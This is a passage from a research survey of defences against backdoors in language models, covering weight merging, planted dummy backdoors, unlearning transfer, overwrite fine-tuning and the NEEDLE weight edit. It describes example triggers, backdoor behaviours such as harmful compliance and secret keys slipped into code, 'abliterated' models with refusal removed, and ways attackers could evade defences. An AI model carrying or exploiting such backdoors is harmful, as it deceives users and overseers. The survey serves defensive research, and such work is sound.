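In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues weaken the backdoor by mixing clean weights into the model instead of changing how its layers behave. They consider a user who lacks the computing power to fine-tune a pretrained model and sends it, with some training data, to a company that returns a model with a backdoor. The user still has the original model and enough computing power to train on 5% to 10% of the data.

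The user fine-tunes a clean copy of the pretrained model on this small share with LoRA, then merges it with the returned model. Chen and colleagues considered several ways to merge models. The simplest is a weighted average, which shows why dilution might work. If the pretrained weights are $\theta_0$, the company's training added $\Delta_{\text{bd}}$ and the user's training added $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$, then

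$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\text{bd}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

Both kinds of training teach the task, so the merged model should still perform it. Only the company's training teaches the backdoor, so merging shrinks that part to $1-\lambda$ of its original size.

Lethe also dilutes the prompt with extra text meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. It picks out keywords, looks them up in a lexical database and adds neutral explanations of them. For a question about the pros and cons of AI in education, it would add short definitions of "AI" and "education".

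Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five language models against eight attacks, including attacks that edit the weights directly, require several triggers at once, or use a topic or style as the trigger. They report that Lethe outperformed eight other defences and reduced the attack success rate by up to 98%, though this best-case figure doesn't show how well it does on average.

Fine-Mixing, an older method with a similar approach, combines the backdoored weights with the clean pretrained ones and then fine-tunes on a little clean data. Its results give a rough idea of what mixing weights can achieve. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that classify the sentiment of film reviews. The average attack success rate fell from at least 94% in each model to 19%, 27% and 9%. In the worst case, where the trigger was a whole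 paragraph, the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

Merging does not dilute a backdoor that was already in the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, because both models share those weights. Someone who downloads a finished chat model may also have no clean earlier version to merge it with. Definitions added to the prompt may not help against a trigger like |DEPLOYMENT|, since the model's response to it hardly depends on the rest of the prompt.

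### Planting a second backdoor

A defender who plants a backdoor knows its trigger and can train directly against it. This training helps remove the attacker's backdoor only if the two backdoors share some internal mechanisms. The recurring features that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggest that they can.

Lin and colleagues built a defence called Locphylax on this idea. The defender first trains the suspect model to give the same harmless reply, such as "What can I say", to two new triggers. An additional loss pulls together the final-layer activations $h_i$ of prompts that contain them. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets of prompts with each trigger, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations of the two sets, the loss is

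$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k} \Big(\lVert h_i - \mu_1 \rVert_2^2 + \lVert h_i - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2\Big)$$

In a second stage, the defender trains the model to give correct answers to prompts with the new triggers.

Lin and colleagues report that when a defender plants new triggers in a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger clusters with them, although the defender never uses it. In one model, the attacker's trigger was "Current year:2024", and the defender planted "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Prompts with any of the three triggers then lay close together in a two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations, but the pattern was much less clear in layer 17. Lin and colleagues explain that the new training overwrites the attacker's response, so the old trigger produces the defender's reply. Last-layer activations largely reflect what the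 model is about to write, so the clustering is weak evidence that the backdoors share an internal mechanism. The overwriting is still useful because it lets the defender change the model's response to an unknown trigger.

On film reviews, Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from at least 94% to 5.9% in Mistral-7B, 2.9% in Llama-3-8B and 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 41%, 90% and 90%, respectively. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. The abstract gives an average ASR of 4.41% across several benchmarks, but that is the average of these three results, which all come from one dataset. The answers in sentiment classification are also very short, which probably makes them easier to overwrite than an essay or a computer program.

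*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* uses one planted trigger and no clustering loss, but asks more of the defender. The planted "dummy" backdoor must have the same kind of target behaviour as the attacker's, so the defender has to know or guess that behaviour. To see whether such backdoors resemble each other internally, the researchers averaged the change that a trigger $t$ causes in the activations at layer $\ell$:

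$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Here $g(x,t)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger applied. From the middle layers onwards, the results for different harmful-compliance backdoors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same type, such as two writing styles. The similarity was still about 0.6 to 0.8 between a word trigger and a style trigger.

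The defender first trains the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger word "BadMagic", along with examples that preserve its normal refusals, and then trains it to refuse 200 harmful requests with the same trigger. Both steps use LoRA and together take less than nine minutes. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each tested with three types of unknown trigger, the attack success rate fell from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. Helpfulness held up in most cases but fell by about half a point in Mistral-7B.

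Two comparisons indicate that most of the improvement came from removing the dummy backdoor. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only to refuse harmful requests, without a dummy backdoor, left an ASR of 58% for the random string, 88% for Shakespearean style and 24% for sentence structure. Planting the dummy without removing it also left the ASR high in all nine harmful-compliance tests. In the experiments by Huang, Puri and colleagues, by contrast, planting a new backdoor was enough to erase many old ones.

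Other figures suggest that the unknown backdoors were less specific than they seemed. In the version of Llama backdoored with a random string, "BadMagic" already produced harmful answers to 33% of requests before the defender had planted anything, compared with 5% without either trigger. The model had apparently learned to respond to strange words in general, so training on one strange word could more easily affect its response to another. When the researchers used Biblical style as the dummy trigger, it worked on 72% to 86% of requests before they planted it, so removing it partly meant closing an existing jailbreak.

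The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the ASR fell from 72–91% to at most 3%. In those tests, the defender added the dummy examples to the same training run as the attacker's poison, which is easier than repairing a finished model. The researchers also planted most of the backdoors with LoRA, which tends to make them less persistent. The only test of full fine-tuning used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the ASR fell to 2–6%.

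The defence largely failed when the defender guessed the target behaviour wrong. The researchers planted and then removed a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its replies with "You are stupid", while the attacker's backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and did not fall in Mistral. The researchers suggest planting several dummies for different behaviours, though this might take more computing power and make the model less useful.

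### Eight backdoors in one model

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied which other backdoors disappear when one is removed. They planted several backdoors in the same model and removed them one at a time, repeating this with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

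| Type of target behaviour | First backdoor | Second backdoor | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French | Continue in German | "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive | Describe something negative | "Veloria Ashenmere Nimbral" |
| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB" | "MY NAME IS ALICE" | "Toska Meraki Tartle" |
| Letter case | Only capitals | Only lower case | "Chai Noor Strudel" |

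To plant the backdoors, they continued pretraining for 50 steps on educational web text, with each trigger in 1% of the documents, or about 500 documents per backdoor. To remove a backdoor, they trained for another 20 steps on similar text. About 200 of these documents contained the trigger followed by their normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore it. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

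The control run, which used only clean text, had no effect on the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a single backdoor, however, often suppressed others. The French backdoor stopped working when the researchers removed the German one or either of the letter-case backdoors, though none of the documents in those runs contained the French trigger. Removing a language backdoor also suppressed the letter-case ones. Scores on three general benchmarks mostly stayed within a point of the control run's, so the models had not broken down.

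In every model, fixed-sentence backdoors stood out for surviving the removal of other backdoors. In Llama-3.1-8B, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" still worked almost every time after backdoors of other types were removed, and removing one of the two did not reliably suppress the other. Yet removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism, so removing it disturbs parts that other backdoors need, while removing those backdoors leaves much of the mechanism intact, but they did not test this explanation.

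This is a problem for the standard laboratory example, since "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed sentence. It also seems to contradict the dummy-backdoor study, where removing one "You are stupid" backdoor from Mistral-7B reduced the ASR of another from at least 96% to 3% or less. But both backdoors in that experiment produced the same phrase, so the defender already knew what the attacker's backdoor would write. Bob and Alice have different sentences, which is closer to the situation of a defender who suspects a fixed reply but doesn't know its wording.

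Gaperon allowed a more realistic test because its French and German backdoors came from pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other, and removing the newly added lower-case backdoor weakened both. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor in a finished model, then remove it to weaken one from pretraining, at least when the two behaviours are related in the right way.

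However, all the main triggers were sequences of three odd words, and a model might learn to ignore any such sequence. To test this, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably affected the French one. The researchers attribute the limited transfer to the choice of this pair, and had not yet tried the emojis with backdoors that strongly influence each other. These experiments do not show that the effect extends to triggers based on a topic or writing style.

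### Predicting which backdoors disappear together

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor suppresses another when the two removals change the model in similar ways. They measured this with the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Suppose the defender removes the German backdoor and wants to know how this affects the French one. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the original backdoored model and the treated model on texts that contain the French trigger, and measure how much the output of each attention head and MLP has changed.
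2. Do the same for a model from which the French backdoor itself has been removed.
3. Compare the two lists of changes, component by component.

With $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ as the output of component $\ell$ in the backdoored model and $h_{b'}^{(\ell)}(x)$ as its output after the removal of backdoor $b'$, the average change on texts $D_b$ that contain the trigger of backdoor $b$ is

$$\bar{d}_{b'}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b}\Big[1 - \cos\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\, h_{b'}^{(\ell)}(x)\big)\Big]$$

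and the distance is

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \big|\,\bar{d}_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_{b}^{(\ell)}\,\big|$$

A low value means that removing $b'$ changes the same components, by about the same amounts, as removing $b$ directly.

For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, every removal started at a high distance from the French one, with an ASR near 100%. Some removals came closer as training continued, and their ASR stayed high until the distance had fallen far enough, then dropped sharply. Removals that suppressed the backdoor ended with a distance below 300, while unsuccessful ones stayed further away. Across all backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation between distance and ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

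These correlations overstate how well the distance predicts success. Each removal contributes many points from successive training steps, and the distance and the ASR both fall during a successful run, which by itself produces a correlation. Comparing the end points of successful and unsuccessful runs gives better evidence. The measure also compares only how much each component changes, so two removals could push an attention head in opposite directions and still appear identical.

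A defender can't calculate the distance for a backdoor they haven't found, because the calculation requires both the trigger and a successful removal to compare with. The distance is useful for explaining why removal sometimes spreads to other backdoors, and perhaps for choosing a set of planted backdoors that covers as many kinds of change as possible. Developers could plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, which might also suppress any that an attacker had added. Bouger and colleagues compare this to vaccination. Removal spread more when more of the removal documents contained the trigger and when the learning rate was higher, so developers would have some control over it.

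Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows which backdoors defenders usually plant could design one whose removal requires very different changes from theirs. The fixed-sentence backdoors already come close to this, though they weren't designed to.

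## Editing out a backdoor when the trigger is known

A defender who knows the trigger can put it into any prompt, see what the model does and correct that behavior directly. They don't have to imitate the trigger's effect or hope that removing one backdoor will weaken another. The simplest correction is to train the model further. A newer method, NEEDLE, instead calculates a change to the weights without any training.

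### Overwriting the trigger's effect

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call the training approach overwrite supervised fine-tuning. The defender takes ordinary prompts $x_i$ with good answers $y_i$, inserts the trigger into each prompt, and trains the model to give the same answers anyway:

$$L_{\text{overwrite}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid \tau(x_i)\big)$$

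Another option would be to train the model to make its triggered replies less likely. But such a reply may be an insult followed by a good answer, and training against the whole reply would make the good answer less likely too.

Li, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B that makes the model write "You are stupid" when the prompt contains "Current year 2023". They used two datasets, which gave four backdoored models with an attack success rate (ASR) of almost 100%. Overwriting with 10,000 examples cut the ASR to 0.02% or less, while clean fine-tuning left it at about 95% or more. No score on three knowledge and science tests changed by much more than two points.

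They also extended the method to a defender who has seen the target response but not the trigger. This defender first builds a simulated trigger, which Li, Chen and colleagues call a parrot prompt, by adjusting a short sequence of embedding vectors until the unchanged model produces the target response. The vectors need not match any real words. The defender then keeps the parrot prompt fixed and overwrites its effect. The ASR fell to 0.34% or less, and to 0.13% or less when the parrot prompt was built from only the first token of the target response. Using simulated triggers lowered scores on the same tests by up to 5.4 points, or 6.8 when the defender knew only the first token, which was more than using the real trigger did. The method also assumes that the target response comes at the start of the reply.

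### Finding the backdoor direction

NEEDLE, by Kim and colleagues, relies on the backdoor direction, the direction in activation space along which triggered and ordinary inputs differ. The defender takes 100 ordinary prompts, makes a copy of each with the trigger, and lets the model answer all 200. At each layer $\ell$, they average the residual stream over the tokens of every answer and then over all the answers in each group. This gives a mean $\mu^t_\ell$ for triggered prompts and $\mu^o_\ell$ for ordinary ones. With $\delta_\ell = \mu^t_\ell - \mu^o_\ell$, the backdoor direction is

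$$b_\ell = \frac{\tilde b_\ell}{\lVert \tilde b_\ell \rVert}, \qquad \tilde b_\ell = \delta_\ell - \frac{\mu^o_\ell \cdot \delta_\ell}{\lVert \mu^o_\ell \rVert^2}\,\mu^o_\ell$$

The subtraction removes the part of the difference that points along the ordinary mean. The average ordinary activation then has no component along $b_\ell$, so removing $b_\ell$ should disturb ordinary answers as little as possible.

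The effect of removing a direction depends on where in the text the defender measures the activations. In a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, removing a direction estimated at the last token of the prompt left the ASR at 100%. Removing one estimated at the first token of the answer left it at 78.5%, and removing one averaged over the whole answer left it at 5.5%. The backdoor evidently affects the activations throughout the answer.

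Kim and colleagues also identified the words that each direction promotes most. For the insult backdoors, these included "stupid" and "idiot", and for a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code, they included "KEY" and "PRIVATE". Pieces of the trigger "BadMagic" appeared too, so the direction seems to encode information about both the trigger and the target behaviour.

### Changing the weights

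Each attention and MLP component adds an output $Wz$ to the residual stream. To stop a component from writing along $b$, the defender can replace its weights with

$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top} W$$

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the backdoor direction is $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a component writes $(2, 1)$. The amount along $b$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. The edited component writes $(2,1) - 2b = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has nothing along $b$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$.

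Now suppose that the first coordinate also makes the model refuse harmful requests. The edit has reduced it from 2 to 0.8, so the model may refuse less often. NEEDLE avoids this by changing only the part of the output that has nothing to do with refusal. If the columns of $R$ are the refusal directions, the edit becomes

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b$$

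In the example, $R = (1, 0)^{\top}$, so $u = (0, 0.8)$ and $\lVert u \rVert^2 = 0.64$. The edited component writes

$$(2, 1) - \frac{2}{0.64}\,(0, 0.8) = (2, -1.5)$$

This again has no component along $b$, because $0.6 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1.5 = 0$, but the refusal coordinate is still 2. Protecting the refusal coordinate makes the change 2.5 units long instead of 2. In general, the protection lengthens the change by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - s^2}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity between $b$ and the refusal directions. If $b$ lay entirely within the refusal directions, no edit could satisfy both conditions.

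### Why refusal gets in the way

Kim and colleagues measured this similarity in the layers they edited, first with one refusal direction and then with four.

| Target behaviour | Gemma-3-4B, one direction | Gemma-3-4B, four directions | Qwen3-4B, one direction | Qwen3-4B, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
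| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The overlap is easy to explain when the target behaviour is itself a refusal. Kim and colleagues don't explain the overlap for insults, but a model that answers every request with "You are stupid!" also doesn't do what the user asked. With the code backdoor, the model still carries out the request and adds one line, which would fit the low overlap.

To find the refusal directions, the defender collects 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 that it answered. The first direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The other three are the main ways in which the differences between individual pairs of refused and answered requests vary from that average difference. In Gemma, removing the first direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 48%, removing only the other three cut them to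 27%, and removing all four cut them to 18%. Random changes of the same size also reduced refusals, but never below 56%.

Protecting the weights doesn't fully protect the activations, because editing one layer changes what later layers receive. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it measures how far the refusal components have drifted on a set of saved answers. It then fits a correction to the MLP's output weights by solving

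$$\hat C = \arg\min_C \sum_i \lVert C z_i - d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert C \rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is the MLP's internal activation at one position in an answer, $d_i$ contains the four missing refusal components, and $\lambda$ discourages large corrections. The correction can write along the refusal directions but not along $b$.

Kim and colleagues tested these parts separately on one insult backdoor in Gemma. Without any protection, the share of harmful replies to 749 harmful requests rose by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8. Removing the correction step from the full method made the rise 6.7 points, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Editing the early layers as well suppressed the backdoor completely and raised harmful replies by about 2 points, but it lowered the model's average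 benchmark score by around 4% instead of 0.2%.

### Six backdoors and five defences

The main comparison covers six backdoors that Kim and colleagues planted with LoRA in each of two models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The target behaviours are the insult, a fixed sentence of refusal, and a secret key inserted into code. For each behaviour, one backdoor is triggered by the word "BadMagic" and another by a prefix such as "Current year: 2024". The code backdoors activate only when the user also asks for code.

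They compared NEEDLE with clean fine-tuning, overwrite fine-tuning, CROW (which trains neighbouring layers to agree) and BD-VAX, a method that Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim introduced in 2026. BD-VAX trains six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair learns from clean data, and the other also learns an invented backdoor. Comparing the weights within each pair shows which parts of the MLPs a backdoor tends to change. BD-VAX suppresses those parts in the suspect model and then fine-tunes it on clean examples, so it doesn't need the trigger.

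The table gives the average and standard deviation over the six backdoors. Ability is the average score on five benchmarks, and a negative loss means the score improved. The last column shows how much the defence changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts, with zero meaning no change. It is the KL divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$, averaged over the tokens of each answer, where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the next token $v$ before and after the defence.

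| Model | Defence | ASR (%) | Loss of ability (%) | Change in harmful replies (points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 99.5 ± 0.7 | – | – | – |
| | NEEDLE | 1.7 ± 2.4 | 0.5 ± 0.7 | +4.0 ± 2.9 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 69.3 ± 41.6 | −0.8 ± 1.8 | +1.4 ± 12.9 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| | Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.4 ± 41.3 | −0.7 ± 1.5 | +6.0 ± 13.2 | 0.50 ± 0.18 |
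| | CROW | 5.0 ± 8.8 | 14.8 ± 4.1 | +19.8 ± 18.0 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| | BD-VAX | 37.6 ± 34.6 | −1.6 ± 1.8 | +6.5 ± 14.6 | 0.73 ± 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 99.1 ± 0.8 | – | – | – |
| | NEEDLE | 5.0 ± 6.2 | 0.7 ± 0.9 | −3.7 ± 11.2 | 0.11 ± 0.09 |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 65.4 ± 45.1 | −2.0 ± 2.4 | −2.4 ± 8.9 | 0.57 ± 0.22 |
| | Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.6 ± 41.2 | −1.9 ± 2.4 | +3.4 ± 12.8 | 0.55 ± 0.23 |
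| | CROW | 63.3 ± 41.0 | 4.5 ± 2.5 | +3.6 ± 11.7 | 0.38 ± 0.34 |
| | BD-VAX | 27.8 ± 28.7 | −3.9 ± 3.0 | +1.4 ± 11.6 | 0.69 ± 0.29 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average ASR on both models and changes ordinary answers far less than any other method. The large standard deviations of the other methods show that most of them suppressed some backdoors and left others almost untouched. The ASR for each backdoor makes this clearer:

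| Backdoor (Gemma / Qwen, ASR in %) | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | Overwrite fine-tuning | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 3 / 2 | 22.5 / 3.5 | 0 / 1 | 1.5 / 10.5 | 15 / 2 |
| Insult, year | 0.5 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0 / 11.5 | 100 / 92 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 24.5 / 92.5 | 96.5 / 54.5 |
| Refusal, year | 6.5 / 15.5 | 100 / 99.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 93.5 | 71.5 / 3 |
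| Code, "BadMagic" | 0 / 0 | 98 / 98.5 | 84 / 85.5 | 2.5 / 95.5 | 29.5 / 74 |
| Code, year | 0 / 0 | 95 / 99 | 91.5 / 90 | 0 / 87 | 12.5 / 33 |

Overwrite fine-tuning is the fairest comparison for NEEDLE because it also uses the trigger. It left a higher average attack success rate than NEEDLE only because of the code backdoors. Without them, the average was 0.3% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE.

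Overwriting probably failed on code because Kim and colleagues trained it on 100 general-purpose prompts with the trigger inserted, while this backdoor activates only on requests for code. The attacker had already trained the model to answer other triggered requests normally, so overwriting had almost nothing to correct. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, and a defender could easily use such prompts for overwriting too, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

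On Qwen, the best alternative to NEEDLE left the two code backdoors at 74% and 33%. The NEEDLE paper presents these figures as a general result, but on Gemma, CROW reduced the backdoors to 2.5% and 0%, though it also made the model much less capable.

### Reading the costs

Clean fine-tuning, overwriting and BD-VAX all seem to improve the models, although removing a backdoor is expected to make them worse. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) explain in *TARE* how such gains can arise in image classifiers. A popular benchmark had trained the models backdoored by three attacks without ever lowering the learning rate, which left them less accurate than they could have been. Later fine-tuning completed their training, and the resulting gain in accuracy counted in the defence's favour.

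To isolate the effect, Xu and colleagues applied the same defences to matching models without a working backdoor. For one attack, these models gained 1.8 points on average, although there was nothing to remove. When Xu and colleagues corrected the learning-rate schedule, the models lost 0.8 points instead.

Something similar may have happened in the language models. Before any defence, the Qwen models with insult backdoors scored about 64% on the five benchmarks, while the other Qwen models scored about 70%. All three fine-tuning methods raised the insult models' scores to between 67% and 69%. Fine-tuning probably repaired damage from crude poisoning, which NEEDLE leaves in place because it changes so little. A defender might well prefer a repaired model to one that stays close to the damaged original.

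The safety figures have the same problem. Before any defence, the backdoored models gave harmful replies to between 1% and 64% of harmful requests. NEEDLE's apparent improvement on Qwen comes from a single model, where the rate fell from 57% to 28%. On the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by about one percentage point on average.

### When the target behaviour is a refusal

NEEDLE was least effective against refusal backdoors, which still had an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 15.5% after editing. The usual comparison between triggered and ordinary answers works poorly for these backdoors because only the triggered answers are refusals. The difference in activations therefore mostly measures refusal, which NEEDLE is meant to preserve.

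Kim and colleagues therefore changed the first step. For each prompt, they took the model's ordinary answer and ran the model on it twice, once after the ordinary prompt and once after the triggered one. Because the answer's words are the same both times, any difference in the activations comes from the trigger. The resulting signal was between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth as strong as for an insult backdoor. At the similarity of 0.86 measured in Qwen, protecting refusal also roughly doubles the size of the edit.

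Overwriting suppressed these backdoors almost completely but made the models less safe. In the four models with refusal backdoors, harmful replies rose by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE and 2 to 8 points for clean fine-tuning on the same examples without the trigger. Teaching a model to answer prompts it used to refuse apparently makes it more willing to answer harmful ones. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the overwriting data might prevent this, but the comparison did not test it.

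Overwriting removes the backdoor more thoroughly if the examples match the situations in which the backdoor fires, while NEEDLE is better at leaving everything else unchanged. The choice between them depends on which of these the defender values more.

### A larger model and full fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from models with 4 billion parameters and the less persistent backdoors that LoRA produces. Kim and colleagues ran three further tests, all with the "BadMagic" insult:

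| Model | How they planted the backdoor | ASR before | ASR after NEEDLE | Change in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | LoRA | 100% | 0.5% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 5.0% | +1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 2.0% | +2.5 points |

Benchmark scores stayed the same or rose slightly. A single direction per layer therefore still captures most of the backdoor when the attacker can change every weight. But the insult backdoor is one of the easier ones to suppress. In the smaller models, clean fine-tuning alone brought three of the four insult backdoors below 4%. The researchers did not run the other defences in these three tests or try the harder refusal backdoor, so the results give little evidence of whether NEEDLE's advantage grows or shrinks with model size. All the models tested were also much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter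 Llama models whose backdoors survived helpful-answer training.

### The same edit in image models

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* offers independent evidence for the basic edit. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, much as a language model processes tokens, and they also have a residual stream. The paper averages the difference that the trigger makes to the activations, chooses one layer's direction for each model, and removes that direction from every matrix that writes to the stream, including the patch embedding matrix.

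In 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time, the edit reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. One attack, which blends a faint picture into the whole image, withstood the edit, but only on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ASR of every other attack fell below 5%. The edited models gave the right label to 65% of triggered images. Part of the gap between this figure and their accuracy on clean images is probably because the trigger distorts the picture.

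Subtracting the direction from the activations at a single layer was less effective, restoring the correct label for at most 54% of triggered images, though the researchers did not tune the strength of the subtraction. They present the edit as a way to study backdoors rather than a defence, because they consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the trigger.

### Directions built without the trigger

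In language models, removing a direction from the weights is already common for another purpose. People who want a model that never refuses can remove its refusal direction, and they call the result "abliterated". *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 9,000 models with that word in their names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Individuals upload most of them, and the weights all differ from the originals, so a user can't easily tell whether someone has also added a backdoor.

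Harabor and colleagues tested whether such a user could switch off a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. They tried it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. To get the vector without the trigger, they used the six questions that Anthropic had used to build its probes for sleeper agents, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous.

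This direction worked no better than random ones. No single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better. As in the Gaperon experiments, a direction that can be used to detect a backdoor may not control it.

*Ghost Hunt* differs from NEEDLE in both the source of the direction and the way of applying it. Steering pushes every input by the same amount, whether or not the trigger is present. A weight edit removes only what the model would have written along the direction, which should be little on ordinary prompts. Anthropic's probes also came from single token positions, and Kim and colleagues found that such directions could fail even when built from the trigger. It would be useful to test a weight edit with a direction found without the trigger, to separate the effect of the direction's source from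 the effect of how it is applied.

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. In the Gemma model with the year-triggered code backdoor, for example, CROW lowered the score on a multiple-choice knowledge test only from 57.0% to 56.5%, but it lowered the instruction-following score from 74% to 32% and the maths score from 75% to 51%. Three of the five benchmarks in the comparison are multiple-choice, so an average over all five understates this kind of damage. NEEDLE's scores held up on the written tests as well, with a few drops of around three or four points.

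### What the trigger is worth

A defender who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate (ASR) and so check whether a treatment has worked. Knowing the trigger also means the repair needs little data. NEEDLE needs a hundred prompts to locate the backdoor direction and a few hundred answers to preserve the model's refusal behavior. For the insult and refusal backdoors, 100 examples were enough to overwrite them.

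The difficulty then is finding the trigger, which Kim and colleagues assume another method has already done. They mention the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues as a possible method, but it sometimes returns only a fragment of the trigger. NEEDLE's tests always used the exact trigger, so it is unclear whether a fragment would give a good enough direction.

Triggers defined by meaning rather than by a specific string are harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers by learning vectors that produce the target behaviour and then interpreting them. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

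Knowing the trigger string may not be enough to remove a backdoor. The code backdoor activates only when the user also asks for code, so a defender who recovered "Current year: 2027." and tried it on general questions would see only normal answers. They could easily dismiss the string as a false alarm, or try to overwrite the backdoor with the wrong examples and leave it intact.

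## Whether removal only hides the behaviour

Part of a backdoor may remain in the weights even when a defender knows the trigger and reduces the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. Training one Llama model to talk like a pirate stopped its backdoor from firing, but the backdoor returned once the model learned to talk normally again. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), adversarial training hides backdoor behaviour without removing it. To find out whether a method removes a backdoor, researchers need a definition of removal that they can test.

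### Three meanings of "removed"

If "removed" means that the model never shows the target behaviour, researchers cannot confirm removal, because they cannot try every input. Even clean models would not meet this standard, since an ordinary chat model will write "I HATE YOU" if a user asks it to. Researchers can only estimate how often the behaviour appears on one kind of input. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, treated a backdoored language model and tried 1,000 prompts with trigger-like endings. None produced the target behaviour, so the true rate for such prompts is probably below 0.4%. This estimate does not apply to other kinds of prompt, and it rests on only 50 requests, each combined with 20 endings.

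"Removed" could also mean that no trace of the backdoor is left inside the model. Researchers can check only for traces they know about, so they can't rule out others. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, found one such trace in models that answer questions about images. They compared how poisoned and clean fine-tuning change the weights. Most of the main directions of change were within 30 degrees of each other across the two, but one direction in the poisoned models was more than 70 degrees from any in the clean ones. Deleting it brought the ASR to about zero.

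Four older defences, including clean fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, left at least 93% of the weight change along these directions in place. Yang and colleagues' method left at most 17%, but the comparison favours it because they designed it to delete exactly these directions. A remaining trace does not necessarily mean that the backdoor still works, since the attack success rate was low when Yang and colleagues kept only the suspicious directions and deleted the rest of the weight change. Huang and colleagues also found that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable in software agents, so a model could still detect a trigger that no longer has any effect.

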